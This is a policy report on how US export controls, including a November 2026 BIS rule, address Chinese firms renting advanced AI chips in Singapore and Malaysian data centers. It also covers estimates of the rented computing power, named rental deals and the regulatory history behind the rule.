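# US controls on Chinese firms' use of AI chips in overseas data centers, and how they differ from the rules of Singapore and Malaysia

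## What does it mean to use AI chips remotely, and why do Singapore and Malaysia matter?

The United States bars the sale of its most advanced AI chips to Chinese companies. Since the first of these controls took effect in 2022, Chinese companies have rented time on such chips in other countries, often in Southeast Asia. In this arrangement, called remote access, a customer uses chips in someone else's data center over a network and never takes delivery of them. On November 19, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, put into force a rule against large-scale remote access. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes the rule as a license requirement on chips bound for certain data centers. Singapore and Malaysia have their own export laws, which mainly cover the movement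 of goods and the honesty of traders' declarations about them. A server bought by a Singapore company, housed in Malaysia and used by a Beijing company can come under US, Singaporean and Malaysian law, but it is unclear which of these, if any, covers the renting.

### What the chips do, and how a customer uses them from far away

An AI model is a large file of numbers called weights. To train one, engineers run text, images or other data through it, and software adjusts the weights slightly after each batch, for weeks or months. Running the finished model, called inference, uses the same kind of arithmetic in smaller amounts, with a new round of multiplication for each user question. AI chips, most of them graphics processing units (GPUs) from the US company Nvidia, do thousands of these multiplications at once. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*, a lawyers' commentary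 on an earlier round of US controls, lists hardware as one of three components of AI development, along with the model and the data. Hardware is the easiest of the three to count and to stop at a port.

The US measures a chip's computing power by its total processing performance, or TPP. This is twice the chip's peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions, times the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The National Law Review (2026) lists a TPP of 15,832 for Nvidia's widely used H100, which corresponds to about 495 trillion steps per second on 16-bit numbers (2 × 495 × 16 is roughly 15,800). The newer B300 reaches 54,000, and a rack of 72 has an aggregate TPP, or sum, of 3,888,000, equal to about 245 H100s. TPP lets a regulator compare old and new hardware on one scale. It measures peak capacity rather than use, so a customer who leaves half the rented chips idle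 has still rented the same TPP. In this report, a "controlled chip" is a chip powerful enough to fall under the US advanced-computing controls, or a server containing one.

Suppose a company in Beijing wants to train a model in Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait from Singapore. Its engineers sign a contract with the operator of the servers, receive login credentials and connect over the internet or a leased line. They copy their code and training data to storage in the Johor data center and request, say, 1,000 GPUs. Scheduling software starts the job on free machines. During training, most of the data traffic runs between chips inside the data center, and the engineers receive little more than progress reports. When the run ends, they copy the model's weights to Beijing, while the chips stay in Johor. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, makes a one-terabyte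 file, which fits on a portable disk.

Distance is only a minor problem for remote users. A signal takes at least about 45 milliseconds to travel from Beijing to Johor and back through glass fiber, a delay that is negligible for a job that lasts weeks and tolerable for a chatbot. Smaller customers rent machines by the hour through an ordinary cloud account, and some rent no machines and instead send questions to a model that another company runs.

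### Who stands between the chip maker and the user

Several businesses usually stand between the company that designs a chip and the company that uses it. In January 2025, BIS reworked its program for pre-approved data centers as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that it never enforced and has now rescinded. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), BIS split the program in two partly because different parties may own the building, guard it, own the servers, run the servers' digital security and use the computing power. The table shows the usual chain. What each party can see depends on its job and its contracts.

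| Party | What it does | What it can see of the final user | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Designs chips and sells them, largely to server makers | The order and, in large deals, the name of the buyer behind it | Who logs in once the server runs |
| Server maker | Builds chips into servers and ships them | The buyer, the delivery address, later repair requests | The buyer's own customers |
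| Buyer | Owns the servers | The operator, if it leaves the running of the servers to one | The users, in that same case |
| Colocation landlord | Rents out space, power and cooling for servers that the tenant owns | The tenant, the staff who enter, the electricity each rack draws | What the servers compute, and for whom |
| Cloud operator | Runs the servers and sells access | The account holder, payments, network addresses, hours of use | Whether the account holder acts for someone else, and often the content of the job |
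| Reseller | Buys computing time in bulk and sells it on | Its own customers | Whether those customers pass the access on |
| End user | Trains or runs models | Its own owners and purpose | How the chips reached the building |

One company may hold several of these roles, and a large cloud firm that owns its buildings holds most of them. Where the roles are split, the companies that sell the hardware are farthest removed from the person using the chips. The cloud operator is closest, but its evidence of who that person is can be weaker than it looks. A network address in Singapore may belong to the Singapore office of a Beijing company, and a reseller's account may conceal a dozen customers. Under the November 2026 rule, sellers must therefore gather records of the data center's own customer checks, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes.

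### Why US law still applies to a chip in Malaysia

BIS enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern exports of goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. *Part 734* of the EAR, which defines their scope, applies them to every item of US origin "wherever located". A US-made server in a Malaysian warehouse thus remains under the EAR, even after a second or third resale.

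Factories in Taiwan make most AI chips, so a rule based only on US origin would miss many of them. For these chips, BIS relies on the foreign direct product rule. A chip made abroad comes under the EAR if it is the direct product of certain US technology or software, such as US chip-design programs. It also comes under the EAR if the factory, or a major piece of the factory's equipment, is itself the product of such technology. Testing machines count as major equipment. According to Mondaq, the rule can cover an item made entirely outside the United States, with no US parts, that never passes through US territory. As of April 2026, the version for AI chips covered chips bound for anywhere in the world. A separate provision covers foreign-made goods that contain more than a set share of controlled US parts, generally 25 percent by value, or 10 percent for goods going to a few embargoed countries.

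If an item is "subject to the EAR," BIS may require permission to ship it, and other parts of the EAR determine when it does. A trader who meets BIS's requirements must still obey the laws of other countries involved, such as Malaysia, and a Malaysian permit does not excuse a violation of US rules.

### The vocabulary of US export control

BIS regulates the movement of items between countries and changes in their end use or end user. Shipping a server from California to another country, for example, is an export. Shipping it from Taiwan to Singapore, or from Singapore to Malaysia, is a re-export, which means a shipment of an item subject to the EAR from one foreign country to another. Goods that pass through Singapore on their way to Johor count as a re-export to Malaysia. Once the server is in Johor, a change in its end use or end user is an in-country transfer, even if the server stays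 where it is. Moving the server to a user or country other than the one for which the seller lawfully sold it is diversion.

A license is BIS's authorization for such an event. BIS may require a destination license, which depends on the country to which the item goes, or an end-use license, which depends on what someone will do with the item in any country. The November 2026 rule contains both kinds. For some transactions, the EAR also provide license exceptions, which are standing permissions for sales that meet stated conditions. When a company has to apply, the result depends largely on BIS's review policy and the conditions attached. The policy can range from a presumption of approval through case-by-case review to a presumption of denial. In January 2026, for instance, BIS published a policy in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, under which it would consider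 certain sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's H200, a step below the newest. Among the conditions, shipments of a product to China and Macau could not exceed half of what the seller shipped to customers in the United States, and the recipient had to screen remote users.

BIS also restricts exports to specific parties through its Entity List. It first published the list in 1997 over fears about weapons of mass destruction, and now includes foreign companies, institutions and individuals whose activities it considers contrary to US security or foreign policy, even if they have broken no US rule. BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016, last updated November 2025) explain that a license is required when a listed party is the purchaser, an intermediary, the recipient or the end user of an item, and that BIS usually reviews applications with a presumption of denial. If a company shares an address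 with a listed one, the seller must treat that as a warning sign and investigate before shipping. This could happen often with data centers, where many tenants occupy the same building.

A list of names is weak because a listed company can set up another company. Under those FAQs, a separate subsidiary of a listed firm does not automatically inherit its restrictions. In September 2025, BIS issued a rule extending the restrictions to affiliates at least 50 percent owned by listed firms, but BIS (2025) then suspended the rule for a year, until November 9, 2026, unless the agency extended the suspension.

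For AI chips, BIS relies on a broader test based on where a company is headquartered, whether or not the company is named on a list. The test starts from Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740—Country Groups* takes the membership from the State Department, whose own list prevails if the two differ. China, Russia and Iran are on it, with 19 others by the National Law Review's count. The chip rules name Macau separately, and A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), another law firm's note, treats Hong Kong as part of China for this purpose. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in any of these places. The Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company is therefore covered, even if its registration, office and bank account are all in Singapore. Employing Chinese engineers does not by itself make a Malaysian-owned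 company covered.

Many of these requirements depend on what the seller knows, and "knowledge" has a broader meaning in the EAR than in everyday speech. The definition in BIS's *Part 772* includes "an awareness of a high probability" that a circumstance exists or will arise. BIS may infer that awareness when a person consciously disregards known facts or deliberately avoids them. A server maker that ships to a three-month-old company with no website and asks no questions cannot count on ignorance as a defense. It is harder to say how much a seller must find out about people it never deals with, four or five contracts down the chain, and much of the dispute over remote access is about that question.

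### What Singapore and Malaysia each contribute

Neither Singapore nor Malaysia is under a US arms embargo, and BIS places both in Country Group B, which includes most countries. Both have close commercial ties with China and the United States. According to the National Law Review, as BIS tightened its controls on China in the early 2020s, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand began to appear regularly among the top ten importers of AI chips, far higher than the size of their economies would suggest. Import rankings are a rough guide, though, because they do not separate chips that stay in a country from those that pass through it.

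Singapore's role is largely commercial. Trading companies there buy hardware and send it on, and multinational groups, including Chinese ones, have regional headquarters there that sign contracts and receive invoices. A sale can therefore be recorded in Singapore even though the servers run elsewhere. For example, Megaspeed, a Singapore company now on the Entity List over suspected diversion, sold Chinese companies computing power from chips in Southeast Asian data centers, some of them in Malaysia, according to Global News. Singapore's government has investigated whether declarations for servers shipped through Singapore to Malaysia were false.

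Malaysia has land and power on a scale that Singapore lacks. Its data center industry is centered in Johor, close enough to Singapore for a manager to visit a site and return to the office the same day. On November 4, 2026, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that Malaysia had 117 data centers with a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts, as Mustaffa (2026) reported in *Sudden chill amid a boom* for Singapore's *Straits Times*. That averages about 200 megawatts each. In the first nine months of 2026, Malaysia approved 86 data center and cloud projects worth RM123.5 billion (S$38.9 billion), or 35.2 percent of all the investment it approved in that period. Across all sectors, the United States was the largest foreign investor, with about RM60 billion, followed by China and Singapore with around RM38 billion each. Some of the Singapore investment may well come from groups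 based in other countries that invest through Singapore subsidiaries.

These figures partly reflect plans rather than working data centers. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* calls the 117 projects "approved", so some may not be running yet, and it puts total investment since 2021 at nearly US$100 billion. Not all of the capacity is for AI, since Malaysian data centers also host social media and online shopping. The 23,500 megawatts need the most caution, and are better read as an upper limit on what the sector might one day use than as its current use. A former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that operators may sign for large amounts of electricity long before they have customers, to lock in the price, because the expected profit can exceed the penalty for leaving the power unused.

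## How much computing power do Chinese firms use abroad, and how do we know?

Two recent estimates put the capacity that Chinese firms rent abroad at the equivalent of 1 million to 1.2 million Nvidia H100 chips, or about a fifth of all the AI computing power available to them. Outsiders have to estimate because electricity contracts in Johor do not show how much of the computing there goes to Chinese customers, and the cloud operators, which know more, do not publish it.

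Analysts state these totals in H100-equivalents (H100e). *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (April 2026), an article in the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, explains that a chip's H100e is its peak operations per second on 8-bit numbers divided by the H100's. A B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, counts as about 2.3 H100e. The measure ignores memory and software, which ChinaTalk considers critical to a chip's usefulness, so a Huawei chip and an Nvidia chip with the same peak speed count equally. If engineers get less work out of the Huawei chip, shares in H100e understate how much the rented Nvidia chips matter.

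### The Institute for Progress forecast

The most widely quoted estimates come from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. Business Standard, an Indian newspaper citing Nikkei Asia, reports that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* ("China gets around US sanctions through clouds"), a Russian summary of the South China Morning Post's coverage, gives the quantities. Remote access now supplies the equivalent of 1 million Nvidia H100 chips out of 4.6 million, and IFP expects 2.8 million out of 8.8 million by the end of 2027. These are shares of 22 and 32 percent, so "a quarter" is a generous rounding unless the share rises in the last weeks of 2026. IFP's total covers Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and capacity on foreign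 clouds. Neither news account gives a range.

In IFP's forecast for 2027, rented capacity nearly triples, while the chips inside China grow from 3.6 million to 6 million H100e. IFP also expects US-designed chips to provide about 65 percent of the 2027 total, or 5.7 million H100e. If all the rented chips are US designs, the remaining 2.9 million H100e would be inside China, legally or otherwise. IFP was still urging Washington to restrict foreign cloud access when it published the forecast, so the 2027 figures don't account for the November 2026 rule.

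The forecast of 2.8 million H100e by the end of 2027 looks high even without the rule. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* (November 2026) uses data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI chips and large data centers worldwide, to count capacity in Johor and on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam, at sites whose tenants are probably Chinese. These sites added about 700,000 H100e between January and October 2026, or 70,000 a month. To meet the forecast, Chinese renting would have to grow by 120,000 to 150,000 a month, roughly twice as fast. Epoch does not track every site, so the true pace in 2026 may have been higher.

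### Why the share moves more than the amount

ChinaTalk's November article puts rented capacity at about 1.2 million H100e, a fifth of China's supply. In April, the newsletter had put it at more than a third of about 2.7 million H100e, or more than 0.9 million. The smaller share does not mean that Chinese firms were renting less, because the November figures imply a total supply of around 6 million. Chinese firms did acquire chips in those seven months, but ChinaTalk had also rebuilt its model, and it calls the new numbers illustrative.

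The rented share also depends on which chips an analyst counts. Training one of the most advanced models takes thousands of chips working together, and rented chips tend to sit in much larger clusters than Chinese-made ones. When ChinaTalk counts only the computing power that Chinese firms can use to train such models, the rented share rises from a fifth to a third. The higher figure is more relevant to regulators worried about the strongest Chinese models, while the lower one is more relevant to those worried about how many people Chinese chatbots can serve, since smaller clusters can do that work.

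ChinaTalk also tried to check its April total by estimating how much computing power Chinese firms need. Its second article that month starts with 237,000 H100e running nonstop for tasks such as answering users' questions, ranking videos and analyzing surveillance footage. It assumes that chips in service work at 55 percent of capacity, which raises the requirement to 431,000, and adds 128,000 for training, for a total of about 558,000. It then assumes that only 20 percent of all Chinese chips are in use at any moment, because others are in storage, in transit or between jobs, which raises the estimate to 2.8 million.

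That is very close to the 2.7 million from counting chips, and the two analysts did not share their results beforehand. But the match is weak evidence, because the workload estimate depends heavily on its last assumption, which the article says could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 30 percent. The same workload implies 5.6 million H100e at 10 percent and 1.9 million at 30 percent. The article's author also allows that both totals could be wrong in ways that cancel out.

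Electricity gives a rough check on how much computing power Chinese firms rent. According to ChinaTalk, the research firm SemiAnalysis predicted before the new rule that overseas leasing by China's largest cloud companies would double by 2029 to nearly 4 gigawatts, which implies a starting point of just under 2 gigawatts. An H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts including its server and cooling, so 2 gigawatts could run about 1.4 million of them. The equivalent number of H100s would be higher if some of the chips are newer, because those do more arithmetic per watt, and lower if some of the power goes to ordinary web servers in the same buildings.

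*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a blog post that predates the new rule, describes the amount as unknown. The estimates from IFP and ChinaTalk are close to each other, but they are based on much the same public information, so they could share an error.

### Smuggled and licensed chips

Chips smuggled into China are separate from the computing power Chinese firms use abroad. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Epoch first added up the diverted or missing chips in indictments and investigative reporting, which came to nearly 300,000, and then allowed for undetected smuggling. The low end of the range is therefore close to the documented total, and the higher estimates depend on Epoch's judgment of how much smuggling investigators missed.

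Epoch puts its median estimate of 660,000 H100e at roughly a third of China's total compute. This share cannot be compared with the estimates for renting, because the totals differ. Epoch's total does not seem to include rented chips. The documented 300,000 H100e equal about a quarter of what China bought legally or made at home, which puts that supply at about 1.2 million H100e. Adding the median gives about 1.9 million, of which 660,000 is about a third.

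Licensed sales had added almost nothing to Chinese firms' computing power by mid-2026. BIS began considering sales of H200-class chips to China in January, and about ten Chinese companies then obtained US approval, according to Reuters reporting cited in eWeek's *ByteDance AI Chip Shift Tests US Export Controls in China*. Nvidia had delivered none of the chips, because Chinese officials discouraged the purchases to protect domestic chipmakers. The licenses reportedly capped each customer at 75,000 chips, so ten customers could have bought 750,000 H200s. Because the H200 matches the H100 in peak speed, that would equal more than half of ChinaTalk's estimate for the rented pool.

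Chinese firms also buy Nvidia gaming and design graphics cards, which need no license because they fall just below the limits in the US rules. The firms bought more than a million of these cards for AI work in 2026, according to *China's AI runs on American chips*, a podcast transcript from the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours. An estimate of "legal imports" may therefore consist largely of weaker chips, while the chips that Chinese firms rent include many of Nvidia's best.

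The categories can also overlap. A smuggler may divert a chip to a data center outside China, where a Chinese company then rents it. An analyst could count that chip as smuggled, as rented or as both.

### Arrangements with named companies

Press reports have identified several deals. The Chinese customers are mostly large internet companies: ByteDance, which developed TikTok; Tencent, which runs the messaging service WeChat; and Alibaba, a retail and cloud group. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, says ByteDance and Alibaba are training their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, and it details a Tencent deal. *ByteDance's $2.5 Billion Malaysia Play Exposes the Limits of AI Export Controls* (2026) covers the largest contract known to involve a Malaysian operator. Nvidia and US officials considered that contract lawful.

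| Customer | Operator or place | Chips | Terms | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | A Japanese cloud provider | 15,000 B200s | $1.2 billion, signed December 2025 | Carnegie Endowment |
| ByteDance | Aolani Cloud, Malaysia | 36,000 B200s | Chips worth $2.5 billion | *ByteDance's $2.5 Billion Malaysia Play Exposes the Limits of AI Export Controls* |
| Tencent | Oracle, a US cloud company | 100,000 | Five-year lease, canceled in early November 2026 | ChinaTalk |
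| ByteDance | Norway | A cluster of Nvidia's top chips | | 80,000 Hours |
| Four engineers from Beijing | Malaysia | About 300 servers | Rented in 2025 | 80,000 Hours |

The two B200 deals cover 51,000 chips, or about 117,000 H100e, which is a tenth of the 1.2 million in ChinaTalk's estimate. The rest of the estimate is mainly inferred from the size of data centers. Three sites in Johor hold about 94 percent of the overseas capacity that Epoch tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. The data center company DayOne runs two of them, Nusajaya and Kempas, and Bridge Data Centres runs the third. Most of the remaining capacity is at an Oracle site in Batam. If ChinaTalk is wrong about who rents space at the Johor sites, its estimate would fall sharply.

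Carnegie found that Chinese customers had reserved much of the region's planned capacity under contracts of five to seven years. It also counted at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities that had sought restricted US technology through cloud services in other countries.

ByteDance and Alibaba also wanted to own chips abroad. A US House of Representatives disclosure on November 19, 2026 showed that they had applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centers in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to ChinaTalk. BIS returned the applications without acting on them. Approval would have roughly doubled the computing power that Chinese firms use abroad. The request is good evidence of demand, though companies may ask for more than they need if they expect a regulator to cut their orders.

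### Kimi K3 and the claim about Blackwell chips

The best-known case of a model allegedly trained abroad is Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot released in July 2026. It scored nearly as high on benchmarks as the latest US models, but a joint US-UK government assessment put it about six months behind them in cyber capabilities. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* reports that the White House said Moonshot had trained K3 on banned US chips in Thailand and on data taken illicitly from US labs. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives a slightly different version of the accusation, in which Moonshot illegally obtained Nvidia's best hardware and accessed it remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand.

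If a Thai company bought the chips lawfully and rented them to Moonshot, the rental was legal at the time, but if someone got the chips to Thailand by deceiving the seller, that was diversion, whoever used them later. The official did not name the Thai party, so outsiders cannot tell which happened. Stanciuc adds that the official had not coordinated the accusation with the Commerce Department, whose enforcement staff began reviewing offshore access a few days later.

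China's embassy called the accusations entirely unfounded, according to Heffernan (2026) in *United States vs China*. Moonshot told Chinese media that K3's gains came from changes to the model's architecture, not from distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Moonshot's statement responds to the accusation about data but doesn't establish where the company trained K3.

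Better evidence of Moonshot's dependence on foreign chips comes from a person familiar with its operations, quoted in Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* (December 2026). The person said that the time between Moonshot's major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all overseas computing power. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told Lin that Moonshot and Alibaba rely on overseas data centers more heavily than other Chinese developers. Zhipu, another Chinese developer, missed the expected November release of its GLM-5.5 model, and a source told Reuters that the new US restrictions could delay it into 2027. But US labs were cracking down on distillation in the same months, which could also have delayed models, so a late release does not show how much computing power a developer had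 rented.

In November 2026, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed on X that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had all developed their latest models on Blackwell chips, which US rules bar from sale to China. ChinaTalk describes the evidence as a "fingerprint" of Blackwell in six of the four companies' leading models, and concludes that the companies must have rented or smuggled the chips. Business Standard's report on the claim includes no reply from any of them.

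The strength of the claim depends on what the fingerprint is. A model's published files can contain number formats that suit one generation of chips. But a developer may choose a format for the machines customers will use to run the model, and many of those customers are outside China and use Blackwell freely, so such a format would be weak evidence about training. Details of how the training run was organized would be stronger evidence.

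Even if DePue is right about the chips, his finding does not show where they were. Chinese users have also obtained Blackwell chips in ways other than renting them. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access* mentions that B300s recently turned up in a data center used by the state-owned carrier China Telecom. DePue's claim therefore supports the view that leading Chinese labs depend on US hardware, but it does not show how much of that hardware was rented and how much was smuggled.

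### What trade data, filings, leaks and satellite images miss

Trade statistics are useful evidence of how much hardware moves to China. Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 percent after Malaysia began to require permits for exports of AI chips, according to 80,000 Hours. But a server that stays in Johor never appears in Chinese import data, even if a Chinese firm uses it. If the permits led some Chinese firms to rent chips that they would otherwise have imported, renting would have risen as imports fell, and the import data would not show the rise.

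Company filings give more direct evidence of who the customers are. DayOne earns 69 percent of its revenue from "a global technology company with a leading short-form video platform". ChinaTalk takes this to be ByteDance, and few other companies seem to fit the description. The revenue share doesn't show how many chips the customer uses, and some of them may be used to recommend videos rather than train language models.

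Most of the details in the table come from leaks, and they go out of date. The 80,000 Hours transcript describes Tencent's deal with Oracle as current, but Oracle canceled it in early November, after US officials raised concerns. Reporters are also more likely to hear of a billion-dollar contract than of a small one. A rental like that of the four engineers from Beijing leaves little public trace. They carried their training data to Malaysia in suitcases, each holding 15 hard drives, because sending it over the internet could have taken months, and they planned to fly home with the finished model.

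Satellite images can show how far construction of a data center has come and how much cooling equipment is on its roof. Analysts can use this to estimate how much electricity the site could use and, by assuming a type of chip, its computing power. The images don't show who the tenant is, and data on who owns chips doesn't show who rents them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* assigns chips to the companies that own them, and notes that most of the largest owners rent part of their capacity to others. A chip that Tencent rented from Oracle would count as Oracle's.

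Since the November rule took effect, the region has had a surplus of computing capacity, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The size of that surplus would indirectly measure how much Chinese firms had been renting. It would probably be an underestimate for now, because some existing operators have until February 17, 2027 to obtain permission. It would be an overestimate if operators had built more capacity than anyone wanted.

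Knowing how much computing power each operator rented to covered companies in a given quarter would settle most of the dispute. For each type of chip, the operator would multiply the number of chips rented by the chip's TPP, divide by the H100's 15,832, and multiply by the share of the quarter for which the customer had reserved them. For example, 10,000 B300s reserved for half a quarter would count as about 17,000 H100e. The total for all operators would replace the estimates of rented computing power. The rented share of China's total computing power would remain uncertain, because nobody has a firm count of the chips inside China.

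Data center operators bill for computing time, so they have most of the records needed to measure how much Chinese firms use. The total would have to include data centers in the United States, which the new rule does not currently cover, according to ChinaTalk. It would still miss customers who conceal their identity by using resellers or shell companies. License applications under the new rule should give BIS partial figures in early 2027, from the operators that apply.

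## Why could Chinese firms rent chips that they were not allowed to buy?

US export controls apply when someone ships or transmits an item, and a customer who rents computing power receives no item. BIS adopted that view in 2009 and kept it for almost eighteen years. From 2022, the agency tightened its hardware controls until sellers needed a license to supply controlled chips to a Chinese company anywhere in the world. But before November 2026, no rule that BIS enforced expressly required a license for renting time on the same chips.

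### A service with no shipment

In January 2009, BIS wrote that renting out computing capacity was outside the EAR because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user" (BIS, 2009). This was an advisory opinion, a written answer to a question about particular facts. BIS was replying to an October 2008 letter that asked how the EAR applied to grid and cloud computing, which were then new businesses. Grid computing customers ran programs on a loose group of computers in different places. Cloud computing customers used a shared pool of machines over the internet.

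BIS also said that a provider did not have to ask about its customers' nationality, because the service was outside the EAR. The provider was not the exporter of what a customer produced either, because the customer got the main benefit from sending the results abroad. An operator in Johor could reasonably conclude that it was not the exporter of a model that engineers from Beijing trained on its machines and copied back to China.

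BIS did set limits. A provider that sent its customers software subject to the EAR, or unpublished manuals on using the service, would be exporting those items. A separate provision required US persons to get a license for any service that they knew would directly help make missiles in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons anywhere. BIS concluded that this provision covered cloud computing, which was otherwise unregulated.

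The opinion also left BIS free to regulate the computers themselves. At the time, exporters could ship some computers without an individual license on the condition that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not use them, in person or over a network. BIS confirmed that such a condition still applied even if the computer's owner used it to provide an unregulated service. BIS made an exception for clouds that spread their work over many machines, because nobody could tell which customer was using which computer.

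That exception fits the cloud services of 2008 better than the rental contracts of the 2020s. An operator that rents 15,000 chips to one customer, as Tencent's Japanese provider did, should find it much easier to tell which machines that customer is using. The provider described in the 2008 letter also could not see what its customers were running. BIS warned that its answer depended on the facts in the letter and that different facts might bring different duties. A large modern rental therefore fits the opinion's reasoning, that nothing is sent to the customer, more closely than the facts on which the opinion was based.

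In its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), BIS applied the same reasoning to an online shop whose customers used programs on the seller's server without downloading them. BIS wrote that "there is no export of software" because the foreign customer sent data to the server and received the processed data, though it said there might be an export of technology. The conclusion held even when foreign government customers used certain encryption programs that BIS restricted.

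### The 2023 rule and the meaning of "for"

The first controls on AI chips, in October 2022, applied to shipments to China and Macau, so Chinese companies could still buy the chips for their offices and data centers elsewhere. BIS (2023) addressed this in an October 2023 rule that took effect on November 17. Under a new end-use control in section 744.23 of the EAR, a seller needed a license if it knew that a controlled chip was "destined for" a covered company. Coverage depended on where the company was headquartered, and the control applied worldwide. A Chinese cloud company now needed permission to import H100s into its own data center in Malaysia.

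A Malaysian-owned company could still buy the chips without a license. The 2023 rule also required licenses based on destination, but only for countries that BIS had grouped together over national security, missile technology or arms embargoes, with exceptions for some US partners. Malaysia and Singapore were not on that list until November 2026, when BIS added them along with Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

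So both steps of a typical rental were permitted. A server maker could ship controlled chips to a Malaysian-owned operator, and the operator could sell computing time to a company in Beijing. It is unclear whether a server maker that knew about the Beijing customer was shipping chips "for" that customer.

BIS's stated purpose supports a broad reading. It wrote that it wanted to stop Chinese companies from "setting up cloud or data servers in other countries" to continue training AI models there. A company that rents the servers can train the same models as one that owns them. But BIS named Chinese cloud or data center providers operating abroad as its target, and these companies own the servers rather than rent them.

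The same document contains better evidence that BIS did not think it had regulated renting. One commenter on the 2022 controls had warned that Chinese customers could move their computing to machines in other countries, "possibly including those in the United States," and asked BIS to clarify its position in light of the 2009 opinion. BIS replied that it shared the concern and "continues to evaluate how it may approach this through a regulatory response," but did not say that a license was now necessary. It asked the public what additional rules might be warranted, how a cloud provider could recognize a customer that was developing a large AI model, and whether providers could comply. Covington's *US Expands October 7 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023), a law firm's alert from that month, told clients that the rule placed no restrictions on companies that rent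 out computing infrastructure.

Another BIS answer supports the same conclusion, but only by analogy. A company had asked whether sending a machine out for repair counted as an in-country transfer. BIS said that it did, because the repair shop was using the machine for its own purpose, but that a technician's visit did not, provided the owner kept possession and control of the machine on its own premises. A data center operator also keeps possession and control of its machines when a customer logs in. However, BIS was writing about repairs and gave no sign that it had cloud computing in mind.

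In response to BIS's request for comments, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) advised against controls on US companies that rent computing power to Chinese customers. CSET's *Comment on Advanced Computing Chips Rule* argued that the headquarters test had already dealt with the most worrying route, Chinese cloud companies running their own data centers abroad. Chinese companies later rented capacity from Japanese, US and Malaysian owners, which the test was not designed to catch.

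In January 2024, BIS proposed "know your customer" requirements for US cloud providers, partly to carry out a presidential order on records of foreign customers who train certain large AI models. The government would have learned who was renting from US companies, but not who was renting from a Malaysian company with no US cloud business.

### What the AI Diffusion Rule would have changed

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses for controlled chips worldwide and sorted countries into three tiers. Exporters had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of it, according to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The rule also covered the unpublished weights of some advanced models.

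Smaller buyers would have had an allowance of 26.9 million TPP per customer per year without a license, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The White House described this as roughly 1,700 advanced GPUs. That matches the number of H100s with the same combined TPP, but the allowance would have covered only 498 of the newer B300s.

The rule would have limited renting indirectly, by limiting how many chips a data center in a country like Malaysia could acquire. The 36,000 B200s that Aolani Cloud was to operate for ByteDance in Malaysia have a total TPP of about 1.3 billion, or 48 times one customer's annual allowance. Aolani's supplier would have needed a license or one of the rule's special authorizations for data centers, and BIS could have asked who would use the chips before granting either.

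The controls on model weights would have affected renting more directly, because a license requirement could apply when a Chinese company copied a finished model back to China. According to National Law Review, these controls would have limited the sale of computing services into China. They would not have covered models with published weights, so a company could have avoided them by letting anyone download its model.

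BIS abandoned the rule 48 hours before companies had to comply with it. Kharon, a sanctions and trade-risk data company, reported that BIS said the rule burdened industry and damaged relations with dozens of countries in its second tier. The agency told its staff not to enforce the rule and promised to rescind it formally, but did not do so until November 2026. A worldwide license requirement therefore remained in the regulations for eighteen months, though BIS ignored most of it.

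### The May 2025 guidance

On the day it rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS issued three guidance documents, two of which concern renting. The first is a policy statement on chips used to train AI models. According to Kharon's summary, US chips or cloud services that train or run models for Chinese-headquartered companies may require a license if the exporter knows of a link to military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The exporter could learn of the link from public information or from the customer.

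The 2025 statement was a smaller change than it may seem, given the 2009 opinion. BIS had always held that a US provider could not knowingly rent out computers for work on biological weapons. The 2025 statement applied this idea to AI models and drew attention to military intelligence, but it did not require a license for ordinary commercial training. A provider that rented GPUs to ByteDance for a video app faced little risk, but one whose customer also sold to the Chinese army had to be more careful, because the same model can serve both commercial and military buyers.

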